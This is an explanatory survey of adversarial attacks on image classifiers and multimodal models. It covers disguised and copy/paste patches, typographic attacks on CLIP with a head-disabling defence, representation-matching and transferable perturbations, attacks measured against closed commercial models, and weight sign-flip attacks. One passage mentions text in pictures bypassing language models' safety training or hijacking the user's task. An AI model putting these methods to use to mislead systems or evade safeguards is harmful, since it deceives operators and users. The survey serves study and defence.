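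- $H$ is the entropy of the answer from a classifier $C'$, which may differ from $C$. The entropy is zero if $C'$ puts all its probability on one class and about 6.9 if it spreads it evenly over 1,000. A low value means that the patch looks like some particular thing.
- $Q$ is the cross-entropy for the target class when $C'$ classifies the patch, and it steers the patch away from that class. If $C'$ gives the isolated patch a 50% probability of being the target, $Q$ is 0.7; at 1%, it is 4.6. The formula subtracts $Q$, so the search prefers the patch at 1%.

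The first and last cross-entropies conflict. The patch should make $C$ classify a photograph of something else as the target, but $C'$ should not classify the patch alone as the target. Casper and colleagues call such patches disguised, and they let the search determine the disguise.

The disguises were good but imperfect. One patch meant to produce the label "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane (the bird), but its colours and markings somewhat resembled a pufferfish's. When the image was shrunk to the size of a patch, it may have lost the details that identify a crane and kept those markings, which would make the mistake less absurd.

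### Results on ResNet50, on screen and on paper

To find out which terms mattered, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the search against the network ResNet50. For each version, they generated attacks with random target classes until they had 250 patches that ResNet50 did not classify as the target when shown alone. They also pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size. With these photographs, the network's mean confidence in the target class was only 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for an even spread over 1,000 classes, so a small real picture of the target barely raises the network's confidence in an arbitrary scene.

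Brown and colleagues' pixel search produced the lowest target confidence of the seven versions. The comparison includes only patches that pass the disguise test, which they did not design their method to pass, so their attack is not necessarily weaker in general. Still, the result shows that restricting the search to a generator's pictures need not weaken the attack.

To test printed copies, Casper and colleagues generated 100 more disguised patches, printed the 10 with the highest mean target confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a backpack, a lemon and a toaster. ResNet50 had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. Across the 90 photographs, mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The standard deviation was 0.318, which is very wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so some combinations worked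 well and others hardly at all. These results cover only the best tenth of the patches, and the 90 photographs are not independent trials because each patch appears in nine of them.

### The bee and the traffic light

The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that it classifies a bee together with colourful balls as a fly. But the circles might have been irrelevant, because a computed patch can also contain inconspicuous patterns that cause the error. Casper and colleagues therefore tested a traffic light, which has coloured circles but had not been optimised to fool the network. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a bee as "bee" with 55% confidence before they pasted in the traffic light, and as "fly" with 97% confidence afterwards.

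The search fits the patch to the photographs it will appear in, which here show bees. When the researchers ran the search on photographs of traffic lights, again with "fly" as the target, the patches showed different features. They also pasted bees into the traffic-light photographs, but they do not claim that the result is an adversarial example, because a bee looks much like a fly.

This dependence on the source class can expose an error that a picture of the target class alone would miss. The search suggested that adding something blue to photographs of Indian elephants would change the label to "African elephant", and pasting in blue objects did change it. Casper and colleagues also computed feature visualizations of the two elephant classes, as a rough substitute for the atlas, and found no sign of the blue. The two classes share so many features that a visualization of either one mostly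 shows the shared features.

These cases show that the errors exist but not how common they are. For each case, the published examples are the 6 of 50 photographs in which the pasted object most raised the system's confidence in the target class, and the average confidences reported cover only those six. People also chose the objects by studying the patches, thinking of natural objects that resembled them, and trying up to ten per case. Still, people have used the general method outside research. Casper and colleagues cite pornographic images that passed automated filters because someone had inserted another picture into them.

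A generator can also alter the object itself instead of placing something beside it. In *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, Čermák and Adam (2021) encoded a picture as a short list of numbers, rebuilt it with a decoder, and changed the activations partway through the decoder. They looked for the smallest change to the rebuilt picture that still caused a misclassification. Changing the intermediate layers produced a longer beak or a greenish tint, whereas changing the earliest layers can turn the picture into something else and changing the last layers amounts to altering pixels. The method works only on pictures that the decoder can rebuild well, and whether a bird with a longer beak still belongs to its original class is partly a matter of judgement.

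### Choosing the object automatically

Trying objects by hand limits how many errors anyone can find. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, therefore automated the step from computed patch to natural object. Their method, SNAFUE, compares the two by the activations they produce:

1. Compute 30 patches with a generator for one source class and one target class, and keep the 10 most effective.
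2. Run these patches and 265,457 candidate pictures, nearly all natural, through the network under attack, and record each picture's activations just before the logits.
3. Rank the candidates by the cosine of the angle between their activations and those of a computed patch. Discard any picture for which the network's ten most probable classes include the target, and keep the best 300.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random places in 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the 10 that raise the target's probability most.

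Step 3 makes the search practical because the network needs to process each candidate only once, whatever the source and target. Without this step, the search would require pasting every candidate into every photograph.

The researchers knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, including the three from the atlas. SNAFUE found working natural pictures for all nine in a ResNet18, usually with features similar to those people had chosen. The researchers then used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source, and the five classes the network most often confused with it as targets, for a total of 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. Of these patches, 3,451 (6.9%) made the network predict the target class for at least half the photographs of the source class. The best patch did so for 963 of the 5,000 pairs.

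As a control, the researchers cut patches from photographs of the target class itself and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% reached the same mark. An object that the network does not associate with the target when it appears alone was thus about two-thirds as likely to succeed as a piece of the target. The figure of 0.0024 for pictures of the target in the earlier experiment was low because the researchers had paired classes at random, had not screened the patches, and had kept them to 1/16 of the photograph. SNAFUE's patches covered about 15%, and its source and target classes were already easy to confuse. The 6.9% may also be slightly too high, since the researchers apparently used the same 50 photographs to choose the patches and to measure their success.

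Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. Because driving systems can fail to detect pedestrians, the researchers used ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related classes as targets. Just over half of the 1,000 natural patches worked in at least one photograph, but only one patch worked in at least half the photographs. The computed patches usually worked in at least half. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) also concludes that copy/paste attacks are much easier between related classes. Computed patches can presumably activate a feature far more strongly than any natural object does, which matters most when the source is very different from the target.

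Many of the errors were easy to describe. Cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and young children made it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to the training photographs, in which cats presumably sit in cartons and children on tricycles. They attribute others to the network grouping things that look alike. For example, black and white birds produced the label "killer whale", and parallel lines produced "spatula". The errors with cats and children reflect a real pattern in the training data, while those with birds and lines resemble the case of the baseball and the shark's mouth.

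People still have to interpret what the automated search finds, and its results are not always clear. The filter in step 3 missed some patches. For example, to turn a hippopotamus into an Indian elephant, the method found pictures of African elephants. In other cases, the ten chosen pictures had several things in common, such as brown animals, noses and green grass, and the results did not show which of them mattered.

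### Written words as learned features

An attacker can mislead CLIP without searching for an effective object, by adding the written name of a wrong answer to the picture. The news site The Decoder describes the best-known demonstration, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after someone put a handwritten note reading "iPod" in the picture. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, calls this a typographic attack and likens it to an adversarial patch that requires only pen and paper.

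Printed words can mislead CLIP because of what it learned from captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied individual units in RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP, and found many that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responds to photographs of a person in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a face detector in the older InceptionV1 responded to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

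Training on captions can lead a network to form units that respond to both an object and its written name. A photograph's caption often depends on words visible in the picture, such as a shop sign or a name on a shirt, and CLIP's training rewards any feature that brings the picture's vector closer to the caption's. Such a unit contributes to the picture's vector in the same way whether it detects the word or the object, so its output alone doesn't show which was present.

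An attacker can use such a unit without writing the target's name. One unit responds to piggy banks and to rows of dollar signs, and OpenAI made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. In terms of the whale example, dollar signs and piggy banks lie along the same direction $v_i$, and adding either one increases $a_i$. Added text can far outweigh the pictured object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. The model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

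CLIP may still have detected the animal or the fruit when it gave these answers. It chooses from class names that the user supplies, and a list containing "apple" and "iPod" has no entry for an apple with a note on it. In informal tests after publication, more precise descriptions greatly reduced the error. Part of the weakness therefore comes from requiring a single label, and Brown and colleagues gave the same explanation for the toaster result.

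### Disabling the parts that read

If CLIP reads words with a small, separate set of components, switching these off should stop printed words from misleading it while still letting it recognize objects. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dyslexify* on five sizes of OpenCLIP, an openly available family of CLIP models.

These vision transformers keep one vector for each tile of a picture and another that summarizes the whole picture. CLIP compares the summary vector with the class names. Components called attention heads copy information from the tiles into the summary. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the vectors it copies from, so a head that puts most of its weight on certain tiles copies mostly from them.

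Hufe and colleagues first located where in the network the written word enters the summary vector. At every layer, they trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict from this vector either the object in the picture or a wrong name printed over it. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network and then rose steeply, to above 99% at the last layer in all the models.

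To find the heads responsible, they printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had originally contained very little, and computed a score for each head:

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

When a head writes to the summary, it divides its weight between the summary itself and the tiles of the photograph. Each photograph adds to the head's score the share of the tile weight that falls on tiles with text. If a head puts 0.5 of its weight on the summary, 0.4 on tiles with text and 0.1 on other tiles, the photograph adds 0.4 out of the 0.5 on tiles, or 0.8. A few heads, all in the second half of the smallest model, scored far above the rest. The highest-scoring one also reacted to ordinary photographs that contained a watermark or a copyright notice.

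A head's score only measures where it places its weight, so Hufe and colleagues also tested how the heads affect the answer. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they set each head's contribution to the summary to zero and kept it there only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. In a separate experiment, shifting the chosen heads' weight from the tiles to the summary weakened the attack, and shifting it toward the tiles strengthened the attack. This is good evidence that the heads carry the word into the summary.

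The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without a wrong class name printed at a random place in the picture. The last column shows a simpler defence. A text detector finds the words and a filter blurs them before the unaltered model processes the picture.

| Model | Heads disabled | Ordinary pictures, before → after | Misleading word, before → after | Misleading word, text blurred |
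|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 |

A printed word lowered the models' accuracy by 23 to 37 points before the change and by 6 to 14 points after it. The experiment measured accuracy, not how often the models answered with the printed word, and a wrong answer does not always match that word. For ViT-B, the word could have determined the answer in at most 53% of the pictures before the change and 33% after it.

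Results on real handwriting were less consistent. On 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, ViT-L improved from 54.4% to 71.0%, while an earlier defence that adds a learned prefix to the class names reached 62.2%. On a second set of 180 photographs, ViT-L improved from 50.6% to 60.6%, but the earlier defence reached 82.8%.

Disabling the heads only slightly reduced object recognition. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. The altered models lost more on a test of word recognition, between 8 and 30 points, which suggests that the disabled heads account for much, but not all, of the models' ability to read.

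Blurring protected all five models better than disabling heads did, and it changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points. It is probably the better choice for anyone who only wants protection, although it requires running a text detector on every picture. Disabling heads takes one round of preparation and adds no work later. The experiment with the heads is more useful as evidence about the model. Only 5–10% of the heads accounted for most of the damage, so the weakness seems to be the misuse of a specific, useful skill rather than a general fragility.

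Hufe and colleagues printed misleading labels on photographs of skin lesions and gave them to WhyLesionCLIP, a model that classifies lesions as benign or malignant. On one set of photographs, the model's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. With its reading heads disabled, the model was 81.4% accurate on the labelled photographs and 84.4% accurate on the originals.

The researchers did not test the defence against attacks designed to defeat it. They argue that such attacks are infeasible because an attacker cannot adjust printed text by following a gradient. This argument is weak because an attacker can still try different wordings, sizes, positions and typefaces and keep whichever works best. The printed test pictures used only three common typefaces.

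### Text in pictures given to language models

Many newer systems pass a picture's vectors to a language model, which answers questions about the picture or follows instructions. Hufe and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which text inside a picture reduced such models' accuracy, bypassed their safety training, or replaced the user's task with the attacker's. These attacks go further than the iPod note because a language model can treat words in the picture as instructions, not just as evidence of what the picture shows.

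Disabling heads may help less in these systems. The method stops the chosen heads from writing to the summary vector but does not change the tiles' own vectors. Models such as LLaVA, an openly available system, pass the tile vectors to the language model, so the misleading word can still reach it. Blurring the text before the picture enters the system would prevent this, but it would also make unreadable the signs, labels and documents that people often want such a system to read.

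## Small pixel changes that alter the internal representation

Pasted objects and printed words are easy to see, but slight changes to every pixel can also alter the network's features drastically, because each feature depends on a very large number of inputs.

### How tiny changes add up

Imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products to produce a score. The attacker may shift each value by up to 4/255, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most damaging choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. Each input then adds only 0.00016 to the score, but together they add

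$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 23.6$$

If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide the direction for each value, most of the contributions cancel out. The score then typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 0.06$$

The two perturbations are the same size in both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. The first is about 388 times as effective only because its signs match those of the weights.

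Goodfellow and colleagues gave this argument in general form. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The shift had to be this large partly because the images have only 784 pixels. People could still read the digits, and the perturbation, which is the pattern of signs of the weights, didn't look like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

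A large change in the score can be correct, since the true class might change too. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) works out when it is a mistake for a classifier that decides by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero has Euclidean length $|w \cdot x| / \lVert w \rVert$. The weight vector in the example above has a length of about 3.9, so a perturbation of length 0.26 reduces a score of 1 to zero. Spread evenly over the picture, that is less than a fifth of one 8-bit step per value. A slightly longer perturbation flips the classifier's decision, and the result is an adversarial example if the true class changes only at a greater distance or in a different direction.

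The example assumes that every input matters equally. If the weight vector has the same length but only 1% of the inputs have any weight, 0.1 each, the worst perturbation moves the score by 2.4 instead of 23.6. Random signs still move it by about 0.06. The attacker's advantage over random noise therefore depends on how widely the weights are spread across the inputs.

The example also leaves out nonlinearity. A real network sets negative totals to zero, so its slopes change as the picture changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the exact points along a line where a network switches from one linear piece to the next. A picture and its one-step adversarial version usually lay on different pieces, and the network switched more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption behind Goodfellow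 and colleagues' explanation, but it refutes only the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear around each picture. A line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight, and counting the pieces doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them. An attack such as PGD can also recompute the slopes after every small step.

### Copying the representation of another picture

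The same accumulation affects the units inside a network, so an attacker can try to steer thousands of activations at once. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did this with pairs of unrelated photographs. They kept the appearance of one, the source $I_s$, and copied the internal representation of the other, the guide $I_g$. The altered picture is

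$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

where $\phi_k(I)$ is the vector of activations with which layer $k$ represents the picture $I$. The search follows the gradient, as PGD does, but the quantity it minimizes contains no class label.

Most of the tests used Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, and a budget of 10/255, at which the researchers found the distortion negligible. They measured success by dividing the distance between the altered picture and the guide by the distance between the source and the guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress, and 0 means a perfect match. In the last layer before the logits, which has 4,096 units, the average ratio was 0.32 with a budget of 5/255, 0.12 with 10/255 and 0.05 with 25/255. The second convolutional layer was much harder to control, with ratios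 of 0.79, 0.66 and 0.45 for the same budgets.

The labels changed as a by-product of altering the representation. For 100 random pairs, with pixel changes limited to 10/255, Caffenet never gave the altered picture the source's label and gave it the guide's label in 95 cases. The other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

Matching a representation is a much stricter requirement than producing a wrong label. A class covers a large region of activation space, and an ordinary attack only has to push the picture across the region's border at any point. Sabour and colleagues altered a source picture so that its whole activation vector came close to that of one particular photograph, the guide. Any program that works from this vector, whether it assigns a label, searches for similar pictures or writes a caption, will then treat the source much as it would treat the guide.

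The altered pictures' internal representations were close to those of the guide pictures by the standards of ordinary photographs. In tests on over 20,000 pairs, 92% of the altered pictures ended up farther from their originals in this representation than two typical photographs of the original's class are from each other. In a smaller test, the altered picture and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases for Caffenet and 87% for GoogLeNet.

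Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered pictures had unusual representations, which could make them detectable. They fitted a statistical model to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and used it to score the altered picture, the five remaining neighbours, and some more distant ones. The altered picture fitted the model well, partly because the model was centred on the guide and the attack had moved the picture close to the guide. But pictures from an attack designed only to produce a wrong label were a poor fit for a similar model centred on their own nearest neighbour.

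Attacks that aim only to change the label also alter the internal representation. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances in the last convolutional layer and found that many adversarial images had moved far from photographs of their original class. The great majority had moved closer to the target class, but this doesn't necessarily put them where photographs of that class normally lie.

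*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a version of the method that can imitate any chosen vector at any layer, so the guide does not have to be a photograph. Such attacks are a concern for face recognition because a system may compare the vectors of two faces instead of choosing from a list of classes. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes Sabour and colleagues' method among other attacks.

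For some handwritten digits and other low-resolution pictures, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the limit on pixel changes until traces of the guide image became visible. The method also often failed on the last hidden layer of a Caffenet retrained to recognize photographic styles, although it easily matched that network's logits. The researchers suspect that the retraining had distorted the layer, so that Euclidean distance no longer measured similarity well.

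More surprisingly, the attack also worked on untrained networks. Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random weights, with the weight vectors within each layer at right angles to each other, and attacked its last hidden layer with a budget of 10/255. The average ratio was 0.12, the same as in the trained network. With ordinary random weights it was 0.26, which is still a large change. Much of the attacker's control over this layer must therefore come from the network's structure. Training makes the layer's 4,096 numbers evidence for objects such as a dog or a car, so copying the numbers also copies that evidence.

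### How the change grows from layer to layer

To show how the altered picture is represented at several layers, Sabour and colleagues computed, for each layer, a picture that would produce the same activations there. Pictures computed from the early layers resembled the source, while those from later layers resembled the guide. When the attack targeted the third convolutional layer, the picture computed from that layer was a mixture of the two.

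They also counted active units, meaning those with an activation above zero. For each layer, they divided the number of units active for both the source and the altered picture by the number active for at least one. If each picture activates 100 units and the two share 60, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%.

| Layer of Caffenet | Overlap after copying a representation | Overlap after an attack on the label |
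|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| Last hidden layer | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the perturbation mostly replaced some active units with others and hardly changed the total number. Two unrelated photographs also activate some of the same units, so an overlap of 12% doesn't mean that 12% of the source's content remains.

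The change can grow because each layer works on the output of the one before. Suppose the perturbation is 3% as long as the vector of pixel values, and each of seven layers increases this relative size by half. After the seventh layer it is 0.03 × 1.5⁷, or about 51%. Random noise rarely grows this much, because the next layer may shrink a direction that one layer amplifies. Backpropagation computes the slopes through all the layers together, so the attacker can find changes whose effects persist through every layer. Setting negative totals to zero can make the difference more abrupt, because a unit whose total rises from −0.1 to 0.1 switches on, while a neighbouring unit may switch off.

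Sabour and colleagues found that a layer's size alone doesn't explain how easily an attacker can control it. Size may help explain why the last hidden layer is easy to control, since an attacker can adjust all of Caffenet's roughly 155,000 input values to match only 4,096 numbers, compared with 186,624 in the second convolutional layer. But a normalizing step after the second convolutional layer reduces its output to 43,264 numbers, and these were no easier to match. The third convolutional layer has 64,896 numbers and was easier to match than the second layer's output, with or without normalization. Depth therefore seems to matter more than size, as one would expect if the change grows as it passes through the layers.

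The researchers also tested how far linearity could explain their attack. They replaced the network with a straight-line approximation around the source picture and searched for the best perturbation within the same budget. In the last hidden layer, these perturbations left at least 80% of the original distance to the guide, even with larger budgets, whereas the ordinary search left 12% or less with budgets of 10/255 or more. Sabour and colleagues conclude that linearity may not explain why their altered pictures exist. The result rules out an explanation based only on the slopes at the source picture, but the effects of small pixel changes could still add up at each step of the search if the attacker updates the slopes as the picture changes.

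### Features that carry an attack to another network

Sabour and colleagues also tested whether their pictures transferred to other networks. On average, 54% of the pictures misled those networks, but the networks usually didn't give the guide image's label. Evidently, a picture that closely matched the guide in one network's last hidden layer didn't match it as closely in another's.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) attributes weak transfer to overfitting, in which an attack exploits peculiarities of the network it was made on. The paper's method adjusts a finished adversarial example to produce a larger change in an intermediate layer, even if the change departs somewhat from its original direction. The idea is that an intermediate layer may contain features that many networks learn, whereas the final scores depend on how one network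 combines them.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used representation matching for the whole attack. They chose a layer $L$ of a network they controlled and reduced the distance

$$J = \lVert f_L(I_t) - f_L(I) \rVert_2$$

where $f_L$ gives the activations at that layer, $I_t$ is a picture of the target class and $I$ is the picture under attack. They then gave the result to a second network. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a budget of 0.07, or about 18/255. Both networks had classified all the original pictures correctly.

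Of the altered images made on a DenseNet-121 and tested on a ResNet-50, 75.1% received the chosen wrong label. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, which had won a 2017 competition, reached 42.5%. With a VGG19 as the source network, the new attack reached 55.6% and the earlier method 37.7%. Both methods smooth the gradient over successive steps in the same way, so most of the improvement probably comes from matching features instead of optimizing the label.

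The choice of layer in the source network was critical. Inkawhich and colleagues got their best results at the end of DenseNet's last block, just before the logits, but near the middle of VGG19. For a given source network, success varied with depth in much the same way whichever network they attacked, so an attacker could find a good layer by testing on a second network of their own.

Inkawhich and colleagues measured the angles between activation vectors for pictures of the same class and of different classes to find out what made a layer suitable. The best layers separated the classes well, but the layer with the clearest separation wasn't always the best. Pictures made from good layers also tended to move farther along the two directions in which ordinary pictures vary most, although their pixels changed less in total. The researchers didn't consider either result conclusive. *Transferable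 Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) later found that the best layers separated the classes well but were not too closely tied to the source network's output. Perturbations that transferred well also greatly disrupted the intermediate features of the unseen network, which supports the idea that the attack works through features the two networks share.

The large gain on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to ImageNet. The best attack made a ResNet-50 misclassify 80.6% of the pictures, compared with 47.8% for the competition winner, but only 2.6% received the intended label, compared with 2.3%. Of the pictures that got the intended label from the source network, 8.6% also got it from the target network. Together, the 2.6% and 8.6% figures imply that the attack produced the intended label in at most about 30% of cases even on the source network, so matching an early layer to a single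 picture of the target class was often not enough to reach that class. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the less accurate ImageNet networks, whose classes were poorly separated and apparently arranged differently in different networks.

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) reports that, on ImageNet, targeted attacks using several layers at once transferred to other networks about ten times as often as attacks on the output layer, and two to three times as often as earlier feature-based attacks. The advantage was similar when the attacker's network and the target shared no training pictures or had very different lists of classes. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the target's classes, so the approach also suits systems with no fixed list of classes.

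### Tests on closed models that describe pictures

Multimodal language models answer in free text, so an attacker can't choose a wrong label from a list. Many of these models process images with an encoder similar to CLIP, but companies keep the weights of the leading commercial models private. Researchers therefore make small changes to a source photograph's pixels so that public encoders represent it like a target photograph, then ask the closed model to describe the altered photograph.

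Earlier versions of this attack mostly matched the single vector that summarizes the whole picture. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, added the vectors for individual patches, which contain details that the summary leaves out. Their attack groups similar patches together and looks for the pairing of groups between the two pictures that has the smallest total difference.

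*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested another way of aligning features on 1,000 image pairs. The target models included versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that reason at length before answering. The method outperformed earlier attacks on every closed model, with the largest improvement on Anthropic's.

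Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, extended the 2025 method and tested it on newer models. They matched each picture in five public encoders at once, including three versions of CLIP. They also gave less weight to groups of patches with no good counterpart, and varied the brightness and colour balance during the search so that the attack would not depend on one exact rendering. No pixel value changed by more than 16/255, which is four times the budget in the arithmetic above and can be noticeable in smooth areas such as a clear sky.

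To measure success, the researchers asked each closed model for a short description of the altered picture and another of the target picture. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. A model that described a photograph of a dog as a bowl of fruit would thus count as misled if the target picture showed a bowl of fruit. The results for 1,000 pairs per model were:

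| Developer | Main comparison | Additional tests in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; GPT-5.6 Terra: 59.6%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

A similarity rating from another language model is less precise than a class label, and a lenient judge could inflate the figures. But two of the older attacks in the same comparison succeeded less than 1% of the time on every closed model, so GPT-4o rarely rated the descriptions as similar when an attack had failed. A success means only that the description matched the target's main subject. The model may still have had some information about the original photograph, which a more specific question might have revealed.

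Newer models were not consistently harder to mislead. The GPT-5.6 models were misled less often than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder to mislead than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than 3.5 Flash. The differences between developers could come from the encoders, image resizing, or the training of the language models, and outside tests can't separate these causes. The results don't cover models released or announced in September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

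The attack has improved faster than these changes between models. On the six models in the main comparison, Jia and colleagues measured an average success rate of 75.0%, compared with 39.7% for the 2025 version of their method with the same budget and encoders. To find out which changes mattered, they removed parts of the new attack in a smaller test with 100 pairs per model. The full attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases, compared with 69.2% without the matching of patches and 67.5% without the variations in brightness and colour. Success rates were about ten points higher in this test than with 1,000 pairs, so the differences between these rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

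Jia and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why pairing the right patches should help. It compares one step of the attack with a step that pairs all groups equally, and assumes that correct pairings move the closed model toward the target while wrong ones move it away. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption directly, so the evidence that the attack transfers comes from the experiments.

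Filtering the image before it reached the model gave partial protection. In the small test, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a network trained to remove perturbations reduced it to 58.7%. The average over six filters was 68.8%. These figures may overstate the protection, because an attacker who knew the system's filter could include it in the search, as Jia and colleagues did with changes in brightness.

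## Changing features and weights inside the network

Someone who can alter a network's weights can make it fail without changing the picture, and may need to alter only a few weights. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reversed the signs of two of the roughly 25 million weights in a ResNet-50, and the network lost 99.8% of its accuracy on ImageNet.

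### Choosing which signs to flip

Flipping a sign turns a weight of 0.8 into −0.8. For most weights this hardly matters. Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers, and in many of them even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, although 16 networks lost at least half of theirs. A small attack therefore has to find the few weights that matter. The basic version does so without any pictures and without running the network:

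1. Consider only the weights in the first ten layers.
2. Rank them by size, ignoring the sign.
3. Take the largest, but no more than one from each convolutional filter.
4. Flip their signs.

A standard approximation suggests why size is a good guide. At the end of training, the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to each weight is close to zero, so the effect of changing a weight $\theta_i$ depends mainly on the curvature $H_{ii}$. A flip changes the weight by $-2\theta_i$, which gives

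$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} (-2\theta_i)^2 = 2 H_{ii}\theta_i^2$$

Deleting a weight changes it by $-\theta_i$, half as much as flipping its sign, and raises the loss by a quarter as much. If the curvature is similar across a layer, flipping the sign of a weight ten times as large raises the loss a hundred times as much. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

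The case for early layers is also experimental, and ShuffleNetV2 shows it most clearly because its largest weights are in its later layers. Flipping the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13%. The largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%, and the largest in the last ten by 0.01%. (All these reductions are shares of the network's original accuracy.)

Of the 48 networks, 15 lost at least 90% of their accuracy after five flips, and 26 did after ten. Most of the vision transformers and all the MobileNets lost almost all their accuracy, and one transformer, ViT-B/16, lost 97.2% after a single flip. Five networks lost only 22% to 36% after ten flips. Size alone did not reliably protect a network. ConvNeXt-Base lost 28%, while the larger ConvNeXt-Large lost 62%.

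A second version of the attack runs the network once on random noise and computes the slope $g_i$ of the summed class scores with respect to each weight. It then ranks the weights by

$$S_i = |\theta_i| + \left|\theta_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i^2 g_i^2\right|$$

This version produced the 99.8% loss in ResNet-50, where the first flip alone caused a loss of 99.4%. The paper's figures for the basic version on ResNet-50 conflict, with a loss of 99.7% after eight flips in one comparison and 51.9% after ten in the full results. The extra information does not always help. After ten flips, EfficientNetV2-S lost 90.7% of its accuracy under the basic version but only 12.8% under the second.

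### How a flipped sign spoils a filter

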